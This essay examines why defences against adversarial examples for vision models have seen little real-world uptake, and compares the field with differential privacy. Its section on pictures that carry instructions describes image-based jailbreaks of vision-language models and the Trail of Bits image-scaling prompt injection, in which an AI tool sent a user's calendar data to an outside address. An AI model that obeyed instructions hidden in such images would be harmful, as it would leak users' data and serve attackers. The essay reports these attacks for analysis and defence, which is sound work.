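The random check also helps a firm decide whether it needs a robust model. Every successful attack is an error, so the share of successful attacks can't be higher than the total error rate. If experts check 1,000 random predictions and find 20 mistakes, the total error rate is probably below 3%, which is less than the 3.7% break-even share calculated earlier for the best matched CIFAR-10 model. However, a check of this size would miss a rare attack, and a single attack may do great damage.

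To test their advice, Raff and colleagues went through eight reported attacks, most of them from a public list kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. They considered a robust model a necessary part of the remedy in two. In one, researchers got malware past an antivirus product that anyone could buy and take apart. In the other, a face-recognition company had left its code and training data exposed online. For the rest, they preferred other measures or thought none was needed. In one of these cases, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government face check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have used fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key. A robust classifier would probably not have helped, because the fraudsters presented a convincing imitation of the right face.

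Eight cases are a small basis for advising most companies, and Raff and colleagues chose the remedies themselves. They also estimated the likelihood of each kind of attack by judgement, and put white-box attacks close to zero because an attacker with that much access would probably have easier ways to do harm. That reasoning fits an attacker who has broken into a firm's network better than one who buys a product and takes it apart.

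The exceptions Raff and colleagues allow are a more serious problem for applying their advice to vision. They recommend that governments, banks and firms that supply models to others work on robustness, and they consider this work most useful when an attacker can extract the model from a product. Many vision systems meet one of these conditions. Police forces use plate readers, border agencies use face recognition, and carmakers sell cars whose cameras and software a buyer can study. One respondent to the 2022 survey saw no point in worrying about model theft because the model would run on customers' devices, where a potential attacker could get at it anyway.

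Raff and colleagues also acknowledge that an attack may cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary mistake, which lowers the break-even share. Their advice therefore suits an average company with an online model and errors that cost little much better than it suits a border agency. They recommend that even the average company postpone robustness but include it in its long-term plan, because they expect adversarial examples to eventually become the easiest attack left as firms improve their other security.

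## Where the research has been used

Some organisations already use parts of the research, although Raff and colleagues advise most companies to postpone work on robustness. Uptake varies among the main cases, and few involve a defence for an image classifier.

| Case | What it is | Level of uptake | Vision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Counterfit | Software for attacking one's own models | Testing | Partly |
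| GARD | A US military research programme on defences | Testing tools handed over, use unknown | Mostly |
| Article 15 of the EU's AI Act | A legal duty to protect high-risk systems | Requirement, not yet in application | For some systems |
| AdvProp | A training method that improves ordinary accuracy | Indirect use | Yes |
| Gmail's file-type classifier | Part of a malware scanner | Deployed defence | No |
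| Glaze and Nightshade | Programs that artists run on their own pictures | Outside the five levels, since the public runs the attack | Yes |
| Image attacks on vision-language models | Pictures that carry instructions | Testing | Yes |

### Tools for attacking one's own models

IBM started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018 and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, according to VentureBeat. ART is a free library of published attacks and defences. The Linux Foundation lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules, which work with images, tables, audio and video. Developers can use ART to run a published attack on a model without first repairing the original researchers' code. This helps because most of the defence code that Carlini and colleagues tried didn't run.

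There is much less evidence of who uses ART. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes the library's users as researchers and developers inside and outside the company, but doesn't name any product they tested. The OECD's *IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, has an empty section for use cases. Firms have little reason to add use cases to a public catalogue, so the empty section is only weak evidence that they don't use the library.

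Microsoft provides the clearest evidence of a firm using such tools. In May 2021 it released Counterfit, a program that runs attacks from ART and from TextAttack, a similar library for text. Microsoft said its red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, routinely used Counterfit against production AI services. Other teams were trying it on models still in development. Microsoft also had outside organisations test the program on their own models. It quoted a security researcher at Airbus who welcomed the program but didn't say, in the quoted remarks, whether Airbus used it.

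Running attacks on production services counts as testing in the five-level scheme. Microsoft didn't say which services it attacked, whether any processed images, or whether it changed a model as a result.

Microsoft's *Counterfit* page lists 50 image attacks that come with the program. Nineteen are algorithms from the research literature, including PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack, though a few steal models or extract private data instead of causing errors. The other 31 are mostly ordinary edits such as cropping, blurring, rotating, and adding text or an emoji. None of these edits needs a gradient, and several resemble what advertisers of illicit content do to their pictures. A tester who ran the whole list would therefore cover both the attacks that researchers study and many of those that people use.

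Counterfit no longer seems to be in active development. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded in March 2025 that Counterfit's code had last changed in October 2023. MITRE (2023) had announced a plug-in, built with Microsoft, that let security staff launch Counterfit's attacks from MITRE's attack-simulation software. The plug-in was meant for people without a deep background in machine learning, like the staff at most firms.

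Microsoft's red team changed its methods as the company's products changed. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team began in 2018 with conventional security flaws and evasion attacks on older kinds of model. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products, with the help of a newer tool called PyRIT. One of the paper's eight lessons is that attackers don't need to compute gradients to break an AI system. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better, and it recommends trying them first.

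Microsoft adopted the field's attack methods, used them on live services, and later gave them a lower priority. Its team could get white-box access to the company's own models, so lack of access can't fully explain the change. One reason Bullwinkel and colleagues give is that gradient methods require a lot of computation. Another is that the model is usually one of many components, and the best attacks often combined weaknesses in several of them.

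### A military programme and its tools

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Matt Turek, a deputy director at the agency, gave the example of a sticker that makes a model miss a tank or label it a school bus. An army's adversary has money, expertise and a strong motive, and so resembles the attacker assumed in the research more closely than most firms' customers do.

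GARD aimed for defences that work against broad categories of attack, and for tests based on realistic scenarios. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four public results, from researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research:

- Armory is a platform for running repeatable tests of defences.
- ART, which IBM had already started, received further development under the programme. DARPA (2021) wanted to make it the definitive standard for users.
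- APRICOT is a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes, for testing object detectors.
- A Google Research repository contains deliberately simple defences on which researchers can practise their attacks.

All four help people evaluate defences. In March 2024 Turek said that GARD had also built state-of-the-art defences, and that the agency had given some of its tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

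One public product of the handover is HEART, a selection of ART's methods adapted for people who test AI for the Department of Defense. It has guides, a simple interface for users who don't write much code, and a common format that lets it work with the department's other test software. IBM Research's *DoD Tutorial* explains HEART's value through the story of an invented tester named Amelia. The tutorial shows what the developers want HEART to be used for, but doesn't document its use on a military system.

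DARPA's later statements suggest that testing had made little progress. Its next programme, SABER, is building a red team to attack ground and aerial vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in DARPA's announcement that no well-developed capability exists to assess the systems already in use. DARPA has an interest in describing a gap that its new programme would fill, but it probably would not have written this if GARD's tools were already in routine use on deployed weapons and vehicles.

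### Standards and law

Government bodies have also adopted the field's vocabulary. In March 2025 the US standards agency NIST published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST (2025) sorts attacks by the learning method, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Researchers have described threat models in these terms for years. Cisco says it co-authored the new edition.

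NIST calls the taxonomy voluntary guidance, so it is best counted as a contribution to awareness, though it may lead to requirements. NIST is writing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025) names the taxonomy as the related publication. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list overlays for agents, language models, prediction and classification. The classification overlay is the most relevant to older vision systems. US federal agencies already have to apply controls from the general catalogue, so an overlay could become a requirement for them if their rules adopt it.

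European Union law covers adversarial examples in Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The article's list of AI-specific threats includes inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, which it calls "adversarial examples" or "model evasion". This definition is close to the broad one in the research literature and does not mention a small or invisible change. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks "where appropriate". The article sets no test, norm or minimum accuracy under attack.

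Most of the vision systems described earlier fall outside this duty, or only partly inside it.

| Vision system | Treatment in the act | Start of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition that identifies people at a distance | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Face check that only confirms a claimed identity | Excluded from the biometric category | None |
| Image analysis in a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk in the act as adopted in 2024 | 2 August 2028 |
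| Traffic-sign recognition in a car | Not directly covered | Depends on future vehicle rules |
| Plate readers, copyright filters, ad blockers | Not named in the list of high-risk uses | None, unless used for a listed purpose |

Cars are the most surprising omission, because traffic signs are the most common example in the literature. The act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle approval system. The European Commission must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under that system, but the article doesn't bind carmakers directly. The act's biometric category also excludes identity checks, so it doesn't cover a bank that compares a customer's face with the photograph on file, even though the bank has a clear reason to fear impostors.

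None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as face recognition, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The act as adopted also generally exempted systems already on the market unless their design changed significantly, so an old face-recognition model could stay in use for some time without new protection.

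Nobody can therefore yet have a record of complying with Article 15. Its effect will depend largely on what counts as "appropriate" to regulators and under technical standards. A provider could argue that access controls, human review and a second sensor are appropriate and that adversarial training isn't. This argument would often be reasonable, because current defences reduce accuracy.

### AdvProp and ordinary accuracy

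Adversarial examples have also improved a vision model that faced no attacker. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), from Google and Johns Hopkins University, introduced AdvProp, a method meant to raise accuracy on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training usually lowers that accuracy.

They blamed the loss on mixing two kinds of image. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network using the average and spread of the current batch. Clean and adversarial images produce different averages and spreads. If the two share a layer, its statistics fit neither well. AdvProp gives the network a second set of normalisation layers. A training step works as follows:

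1. Compute adversarial versions of a batch of photographs, using the second set of layers.
2. Pass the clean photographs through the ordinary layers and compute their loss.
3. Pass the adversarial versions through the second set and compute theirs.
4. Add the losses and update the weights, nearly all of which the two routes share.

After training, the developer discards the second set of normalisation layers, so the finished model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. The shared weights were trained on both clean and adversarial images, while the remaining normalisation layers use statistics from clean images only.

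AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then one of the best image classifiers, by 0.7 percentage points on ImageNet and by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. With AdvProp, the larger EfficientNet-B8 reached 85.5% on ImageNet without extra training data, beating an earlier model trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

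With five attack steps, the improvement required about seven gradient computations per training step instead of one: five for the attack, one for the clean images and one for the adversarial images. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) later reduced the computation to roughly the amount needed for ordinary training.

Google released trained AdvProp models, and a widely used library of image models still distributed them years later, but the method didn't become standard practice. Tan and Le, two of the original researchers, left it out of their training recipe for EfficientNetV2 in 2021 and used ways of varying the images that took less computation. Vision transformers, which became popular at about the same time, normally lack the batch normalisation layers that AdvProp duplicates. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2021) adapted the approach in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves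 ViT Performance* and gained 1.82 points on ImageNet with one such network.

AdvProp is a case of indirect use. Anyone who built a product on the released models used adversarial examples, possibly without knowing it, but public documents don't show how many people did. It is good evidence that the research taught people something about training image models. It isn't evidence of better security, because Xie and colleagues didn't design the finished network to resist attacks.

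### The file-type classifier in Gmail

The best-documented deployed defence is outside computer vision, in Magika, a neural network that Google uses to recognise file types. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked the version in Gmail and then helped Google's engineers to change it.

Gmail can't practically run its most thorough malware scanners on every attachment. It first checks for known signatures, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika helps identify the type. If it mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs. An attacker can then get malware through without fooling any malware detector.

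Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model, and Gmail ran it with the same weights. Attackers therefore had full white-box access to part of a production system. Practitioners in the 2023 survey reported this situation for only about 4% of their systems.

Nasr and colleagues chose which bytes to alter using a gradient-based method first developed for attacking language models. They altered only bytes that could change without breaking the file's format or function. Across seven common file types, changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of the model's input, fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through the whole system to their own account.

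The full demonstration was narrower than the 90% figure and used a single malicious PDF that common antivirus scanners already missed. The attack also had to get past other checks in Gmail, and the resulting attachment would open normally on some computers but not others. Nasr and colleagues don't report that any criminal had used the weakness.

They then looked for a defence that would keep Magika accurate. They assumed that Google would keep its production model's weights secret, and that the attacker could train substitutes from the public code and similar data.

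| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the same model from a different random start | Transfer success fell from 90% to 35% with 10 bytes changed, but attackers could recover most of it by training more substitutes |
| Use a different network design | Harder to attack, but varied substitutes improved the attack |
| Read different parts of the file | Many substitutes raised success above 90% again |
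| Adversarial training | Resisted small changes, but lost accuracy on ordinary files |
| Train the public model so that its gradients differ from the private one's | Helped against attackers with few substitutes |
| Scramble the bytes with a secret key | 20% success with 50 bytes changed, against 512 substitutes |

Adversarial training, the standard defence for images, lost out because it reduced accuracy on ordinary files. When the researchers trained against changes of 10 bytes, accuracy fell from 99% to 97%, which tripled the errors from 10,000 to 30,000 per million files. Training against changes of 15 bytes lowered accuracy to below 90%. Nearly every attack still succeeded once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for.

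Suppose that adversarial training prevented every attack that succeeds against the undefended model, a saving of 90 points. Under the earlier break-even formula, it would reduce total errors only if attackers altered more than 2 / (2 + 90), or 2.2%, of all files. If one successful attack did as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the threshold would fall to about one file in 4,500. Gmail could conceivably face attacks at that rate in some file types, but adversarial training fell well short of preventing every attack.

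The defence that Google deployed scrambles each file with a secret key before passing it to the network. The software cuts the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and puts each block through one round of AES, a standard cipher. Google trains its private model on the scrambled blocks. An attacker who knows the procedure but not the key can only train substitute models on differently scrambled data, so their gradients point to the wrong bytes.

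The number of rounds is a compromise. AES normally uses ten or more, which would make the blocks look random and leave the network no pattern to learn. A single normal round spreads a change in one byte to only four bytes of its block, so much of the pattern survives. Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy dropped as they added rounds. One round had little effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file.

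Against this version, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. The original attacker, who succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes, had the production model's weights. This one didn't, so part of the improvement came from keeping the new weights private. The other defences in the table are a fairer comparison because they also kept the production model private, and attackers with enough substitutes got past most of them.

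Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the protection has limits. Someone could still attack the private model directly by obtaining it or by sending it a very large number of test files. Large random changes also sometimes fooled it. They also doubt that the number of altered bytes is a good measure of an attacker's effort, since nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious file and an attacker can change thousands. They aimed to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the scanner, a more modest goal than solving the problem of adversarial examples.

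This is a strong case of uptake. Researchers used gradients to find a flaw in a very widely used product, and the firm deployed a defence that the researchers had tested against informed attackers. But the case depended on unusual conditions, including published weights and researchers who worked at the firm. Nasr and colleagues think the defence may work because file types differ so much from one another, and they don't know whether it would work on harder tasks. Scrambling a photograph's pixels could easily destroy the shapes that a vision model needs.

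### Artists who run perturbations on their own pictures

Members of the public have used gradient-based perturbations on a large scale through Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from the University of Chicago. Artists use the programs to alter their pictures before posting them online. The alterations are meant to interfere with image generators trained on the pictures without permission.

Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) introduced the first program in *Glaze*. An image generator can learn to imitate an artist from a few examples. Glaze picks a different style, makes a version of the artist's picture in that style, and perturbs the original so that the generator's image encoder, which turns pictures into lists of features, gives the two similar features. A person still sees the artist's own style, but the generator learns a style closer to the other one. Glaze limits the perturbation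 with a measure of perceptual similarity instead of an lp norm.

Nightshade, from the same laboratory, poisons the generator's general knowledge. A picture of a dog may be altered to have the features of a cat, and a model that trains on enough such pictures starts drawing cats when users ask for dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) reported in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a generator's response to a particular prompt. Nightshade attacks a model's training, but it uses the same kind of optimised perturbation as an attack on a finished model.

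Artists were keen to have these tools. The University of Cambridge put their combined downloads at almost nine million when it announced a study of the tools' weaknesses in 2025. The number of active users must be lower, since one person can download a program several times or never use it. Even so, no defence for an image classifier has a public following this large.

Glaze and Nightshade also reverse the usual roles, because the artist makes the perturbation and the company or hobbyist training the generator has to defend against it. The perturbation really does have to be invisible, since the artist wants human visitors to enjoy the picture. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a case with this requirement in 2018 and found none. This one arose only after image generators became good enough to threaten artists' income.

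The protection is unreliable, however. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2025), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and similar tools against people who try to remove the perturbation. Simple, widely available methods, such as image-upscaling software, were enough to make good imitations possible again. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues then built *LightShed* (2025), which learns to recognise and remove the perturbations. It detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy.

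This is largely because artists lack the advantage of moving second that adversarial attackers usually have. After publishing a picture, an artist can't change the copies that others have saved, while the person training a generator can wait for better removal methods. Glaze's developers have said that it isn't a permanent solution.

Artists may still benefit, because removing perturbations from a huge collection takes effort and a company that scrapes pictures indiscriminately may not bother. But an artist who relies on Glaze to stop a determined imitator could be worse off than one who keeps the pictures offline, for the same reason that Cullen and colleagues worry about the word "guarantee".

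### Pictures that carry instructions

Image attacks made older classifiers produce wrong labels. They have a new use against vision-language models, which take both pictures and text and answer in text. An altered picture can make a chatbot give forbidden advice, or make an agent (a system that uses software on someone's behalf) send data to a stranger.

Researchers have applied the older techniques to newer kinds of model. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* found in 2023 that optimised images could make early vision-language models produce harmful text they would otherwise refuse to write. The August 2026 entries in Waseda University's list include at least five papers on attacks or defences for vision-language-action models, which control robots. Their titles mention adversarial patches, textures and certified defences, which are all familiar from work on image classifiers.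 These papers show that researchers find the methods useful, but do not show whether companies do.

For attackers, writing plain text in an image is a serious alternative to optimising the image. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test in which Microsoft's red team tried to get a vision-language model to help with illegal activities. The model usually refused when the request came as ordinary text, but often complied when the same kind of request was written in an image. The researchers attribute this to insufficient safety training for images and give no success rates.

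The two approaches differ in what they need and in what would stop them.

| | Optimised image | Readable text in an image |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Usually a model's weights, and computing time | An image editor |
| Transfer to other models | Often poor | Good, if the other model can read |
| What a person sees | Little or nothing unusual | The text, unless nobody looks |
| Would a model trained to resist small perturbations be safer? | Probably | No, since it reads the text correctly |

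The main weakness of optimised images against commercial models, whose weights are secret, is poor transfer from one model to another. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). Images optimised against one or several open models reliably worked on those models but hardly ever on others. Written instructions don't have this problem, because developers try to make every model able to read.

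When the victim is the person uploading the picture, readable text is a weak form of attack because the user will probably notice a paragraph of strange commands. The attacker therefore has a good reason to hide the instructions, which makes this case closer to the invisible attacks in the research literature than the stop sign or the altered cheque was. That reason disappears when an agent browses the web unattended, because nobody is looking at the images.

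In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed a way to hide written instructions in pictures in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. Many products shrink large pictures before giving them to a model. The researchers made pictures that looked harmless to the user at full size but showed instructions in the smaller version the model received. The technique worked on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface, its command-line tool and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, an AI agent from another company. In one demonstration the command-line tool sent data from a user's calendar to an outside address.

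The demonstration drew directly on academic work. The attack by Xiao and others on the shrinking step dates from 2019, and other researchers analysed such attacks the following year. At the time, an attacker could gain little more than a wrong label. The flaw became more serious when companies connected models to calendars and email, although the attack had changed very little.

This is hard to credit to research on norm-bounded perturbations, though. The optimisation targets the image-shrinking software, which is simple and often public, and doesn't require the neural network's gradients. As with the original attack, a more robust model wouldn't help.

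Google told the press that the data theft wasn't a vulnerability in the default configuration of its command-line tool, because a user would first have to turn off the approval step. It said it would add a clearer warning for users who do. Google's response addresses the calendar demonstration but not the mismatch between the image the user sees and the one the model receives. Trail of Bits recommended that products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures, or at least show users the version the model will receive. It also advised asking for confirmation before a model takes any sensitive action.

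## What low uptake shows about a research field

Most vision products run without the defences that researchers have published, so it is tempting to conclude that the research achieved little. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The field aimed to make real systems more secure.
2. People who run such systems adopt security methods that are useful to them.
3. They haven't adopted these methods.
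4. So the field has made little progress towards its aim.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The third is broadly right for defences built into image classifiers, though companies may be keeping some of them secret. Companies have, however, used the field's attack methods. The first two premises need more qualification.

### What the field was for, and who was buying

Many defence papers advertised a gain in security, but the work on deep networks began with a different aim. Carlini's slides for *Adversarial attacks that matter* describe the first papers, from 2013 and 2014, as entirely about generalisation, meaning how well a model handles inputs it wasn't trained on. A parallel line of work considered security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists security as one of three common reasons for studying defences. Another is to measure progress towards human abilities,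 since small changes that people cope with easily can push a network's accuracy below that of the most uninformed person. A firm's decision not to install a defence is not evidence about that kind of progress.

Researchers who promised security in a paper can't switch to a more convenient aim afterward, so it is fair to judge the paper by whether it made systems more secure.

The second premise is the weakest. To adopt a useful defence, a firm has to know about it, expect the attack, be able to install it and have no cheaper alternative. Surveys of practitioners suggest that many firms do not expect an attack, because they see no route or motive for one.

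Low uptake is weaker evidence against a method when firms would often ignore it even if it worked. Suppose a defence is equally likely to be useful or useless, and firms ignore useless defences 95% of the time. If they would also ignore a useful one 80% of the time, because few of them expect attacks, then learning that they ignored it lowers the probability that it is useful from 50% to 46%. If they would ignore a useful one only 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 10%. A photo-sorting service is probably close to the first case. A company whose image filter faces spammers every day is closer to the second, so its refusal to adopt a defence is stronger evidence that the defence is useless.

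### Four readings of the same record

At least four accounts fit the fact that few firms use the defences. They differ in what else one would expect to find.

| Reading | Benchmark scores | Transfer to new threats | Demand once attackers appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field stagnated | Flat, or gains that vanish under better attacks | Little | Firms try the defences and drop them |
| It solved the wrong problem | Real gains | Little outside the norm limit | Firms buy something else |
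| It was basic science with no immediate user | Less important than explanations | Ideas and tools turn up in other research | No particular demand for defences |
| It was early | Steady gains | Enough to be worth adapting | Firms adopt the defences soon afterwards |

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen since 2018, but most of the gain came by October 2020. In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini recalls that the trend in 2020 had made him optimistic. If it had continued in a straight line, accuracy would have reached something like 90% by the time of the talk, but it levelled off.

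Carlini made a harsher comparison two years earlier, in the slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022). Cryptographers took less than six years to reach AES, the standard cipher, which he calls "basically perfect". After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. The comparison is a little unfair, because cipher designers can choose any function that is hard to reverse, whereas a classifier has to match human judgements about what a cat looks like, which nobody can write down as a formula.

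Higher scores are real progress on the problem, but some of the gains came from outside robustness research. In the same slides, Carlini names certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that surprised him most, and compares six years of training robust networks with a single diffusion model. The best CIFAR-10 scores also depend on diffusion models, which researchers had developed for other purposes.

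In the 2018 experiments, robustness within a norm limit carried over poorly to other attacks. The techniques for computing perturbations transferred much better, and people have since used them to train more accurate image models, find a flaw in Gmail and disguise artists' styles. The first finding fits the "wrong problem" reading, and the second fits the "basic science" reading.

Operators in several areas already face attackers, which partly tests the demand for robust models. They have relied on account checks, liveness tests and the law to deal with spam, borrowed faces and hidden number plates. This doesn't look like the rush to robust models one would expect if the research had merely come too soon. But most of these attackers use crude methods, so the research could still be early for a different kind of attacker, one who needs optimised perturbations and isn't yet common.

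### Differential privacy and the early reading

Supporters of the early reading can point to fields that waited years for a user. A good example is differential privacy, which *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) traces to a 2006 definition by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith. It applies to methods that add randomness to statistics about people before releasing them. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

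Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

This ε limits a loss of privacy and is unrelated to the limit on a perturbation. When it is small, each output is almost equally likely whichever of the two records the dataset contains. Someone who sees the output can therefore learn very little from it about that person, whatever else they know.

In randomised response, an old survey technique, each person tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again to choose "yes" or "no" at random. Each person can therefore deny their own answer, but researchers can still estimate the true share for the group. Someone whose true answer is "yes" reports "yes" three times in four, compared with one time in four for someone whose true answer is "no". The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 40% of 10,000 people report "yes", the estimated true share is 2 × 40% − 50%,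 or 30%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) applied randomised response in a new way to collect statistics from software on users' own devices, and discussed its deployment at Google. Apple followed in 2016. It wanted to know which emoji people choose most often and which websites might drain a battery, but the data that could answer these questions, such as what people type, is personal. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* explains that the user's device alters the data before sending it.

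Researchers brought differential privacy to Apple themselves. According to the conference biography for Thakurta's *Differential Privacy* (2017), he was the main designer of the algorithms Apple deployed in iOS 10. He had written his doctorate under Adam Smith, one of the four people who defined differential privacy in 2006.

The US Census Bureau had the most pressing need, because federal law forbids it to publish data that identifies a person. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, count about 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, derived from about 1.5 billion attributes of people and homes. Each statistic works like an equation, and with enough equations someone can work out the individual attributes. For example, if one table gives a block five residents with a mean age of 40, and another gives its four white residents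 a mean age of 35, the fifth resident must be 60.

The Bureau's staff used a small part of the 2010 tables to rebuild records for individual people, and 91.8% of the records matched the confidential file on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. A matching record doesn't include a name, so an attacker would still have to link it to another database. But Abowd and Hawes point out that large databases of personal records are now common.

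The Bureau responded with a differentially private system for the 2020 census. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes it as one of the largest deployments of differential privacy, and arguably the one with the highest stakes.

| | Differential privacy | Defences against norm-bounded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Who needed it | A statistical agency with a legal duty of confidentiality, and firms that wanted to learn from personal data | Firms whose attackers would alter images only slightly, few of which anyone has identified |
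| What it guarantees | A limit on what the output reveals about one person, whatever the attacker knows | Nothing for adversarial training; for certified defences, an unchanged label within a stated distance |
| What it costs | Less accurate statistics, especially for small groups | Less accuracy on ordinary images |
| What led to adoption | At the Census Bureau, the law and a successful test attack; at Apple, access to useful data | No comparable pressure yet, since the EU's duty won't apply before December 2027 |

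Differential privacy limits the harm whatever method the attacker uses, while a certified defence limits only one method of causing it. A firm that installed a certified defence would still have to worry about most of the same attacks.

The Bureau also acted on a test attack by its own staff. Researchers have run many test attacks on vision models without a comparable effect, probably because no law requires most firms to keep their models from misreading images.

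The timing also weakens the argument that uptake is low because the research is still early. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) counts OnTheMap, a Census Bureau product, among the first practical uses of differential privacy, ahead of Google's. The definition had an official user within eight years. After twelve years, Google and Apple were using it too, and the Bureau had begun planning for the 2020 census. Research on adversarial examples for deep vision models passed its twelfth year at the end of 2025, and its defences had not been adopted on a similar scale. By this standard uptake is late, unless the wait should be counted from when the relevant attackers appear rather than from the first paper.

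Any such precedent also comes from a biased selection. People know the history of differential privacy because organisations adopted it, and few write histories of methods that nobody used. If 100 research fields had no outside users after twelve years and ten of them found some later, those ten would make encouraging stories, but a field picked at random from the hundred would have only a 10% chance of finding outside users. A fair comparison would need a list of fields drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. The same objection applies to Carlini's comparison with AES, which makes the field look bad because AES is one of the great successes of computer security.

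### Weak methods in use and sound ones out of use

The census also shows that an organisation can use a weak method for decades. Until 1990 the Bureau protected people mainly by withholding tables about very small groups. Abowd and Hawes write that it changed course because users disliked the gaps and it realised that withholding tables gave too little protection. It switched to swapping, which exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households nearby, and used it for three censuses. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) concludes that the 2010 protections, including swapping, had failed. An observer in 2010 who measured progress by official use would have rated swapping well above differential privacy.

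Adopters of a sound method may also use it in a weak form. *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) praised Apple's deployment but called for full transparency about its choices and for meaningful limits on the privacy loss permitted per day and over a device's lifetime. The limits matter because losses add up. One report with an ε of 1 can raise a suspicion from even odds to at most 73%, but ten such reports can raise it to as much as 99.995%. A survey of only whether firms use differential privacy would not distinguish between these cases.

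It is a mistake to overlook a sound method because few people use it. According to *Challenges and Opportunities for Differential Privacy in the U.S. Federal Government*, no US agency besides the Census Bureau had made prominent use of differential privacy by 2024. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024), by Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii of Google, calls it the gold standard for releasing statistics, yet says that it "has not achieved widespread adoption" in everyday data use. They argue that this is because a worst-case guarantee still leaves the user with the difficult questions it was meant to avoid, about what needs protecting and how much. Firms considering certified defences face a similar problem when they choose a norm and a radius.

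Sometimes a simpler remedy is in place before researchers develop their own. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that published totals from a genetic study could reveal whether a particular person had taken part. The US National Institutes of Health restricted access to such totals within weeks. Researchers later worked out how to publish them with differential privacy, but by then the restriction had dealt with the immediate problem.

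In June 2026 the Census Bureau lost permission to use the method. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bars the Bureau and its sister agency for economic statistics from adding noise to any statistical product. They must instead publish coarser figures or, as a last resort, withhold them. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the order covers only new products, and the Bureau's large annual survey has until 2029 to change over completely. In September the ban was still in force and had delayed some survey results, according to WVIA's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference in census data* (2026).

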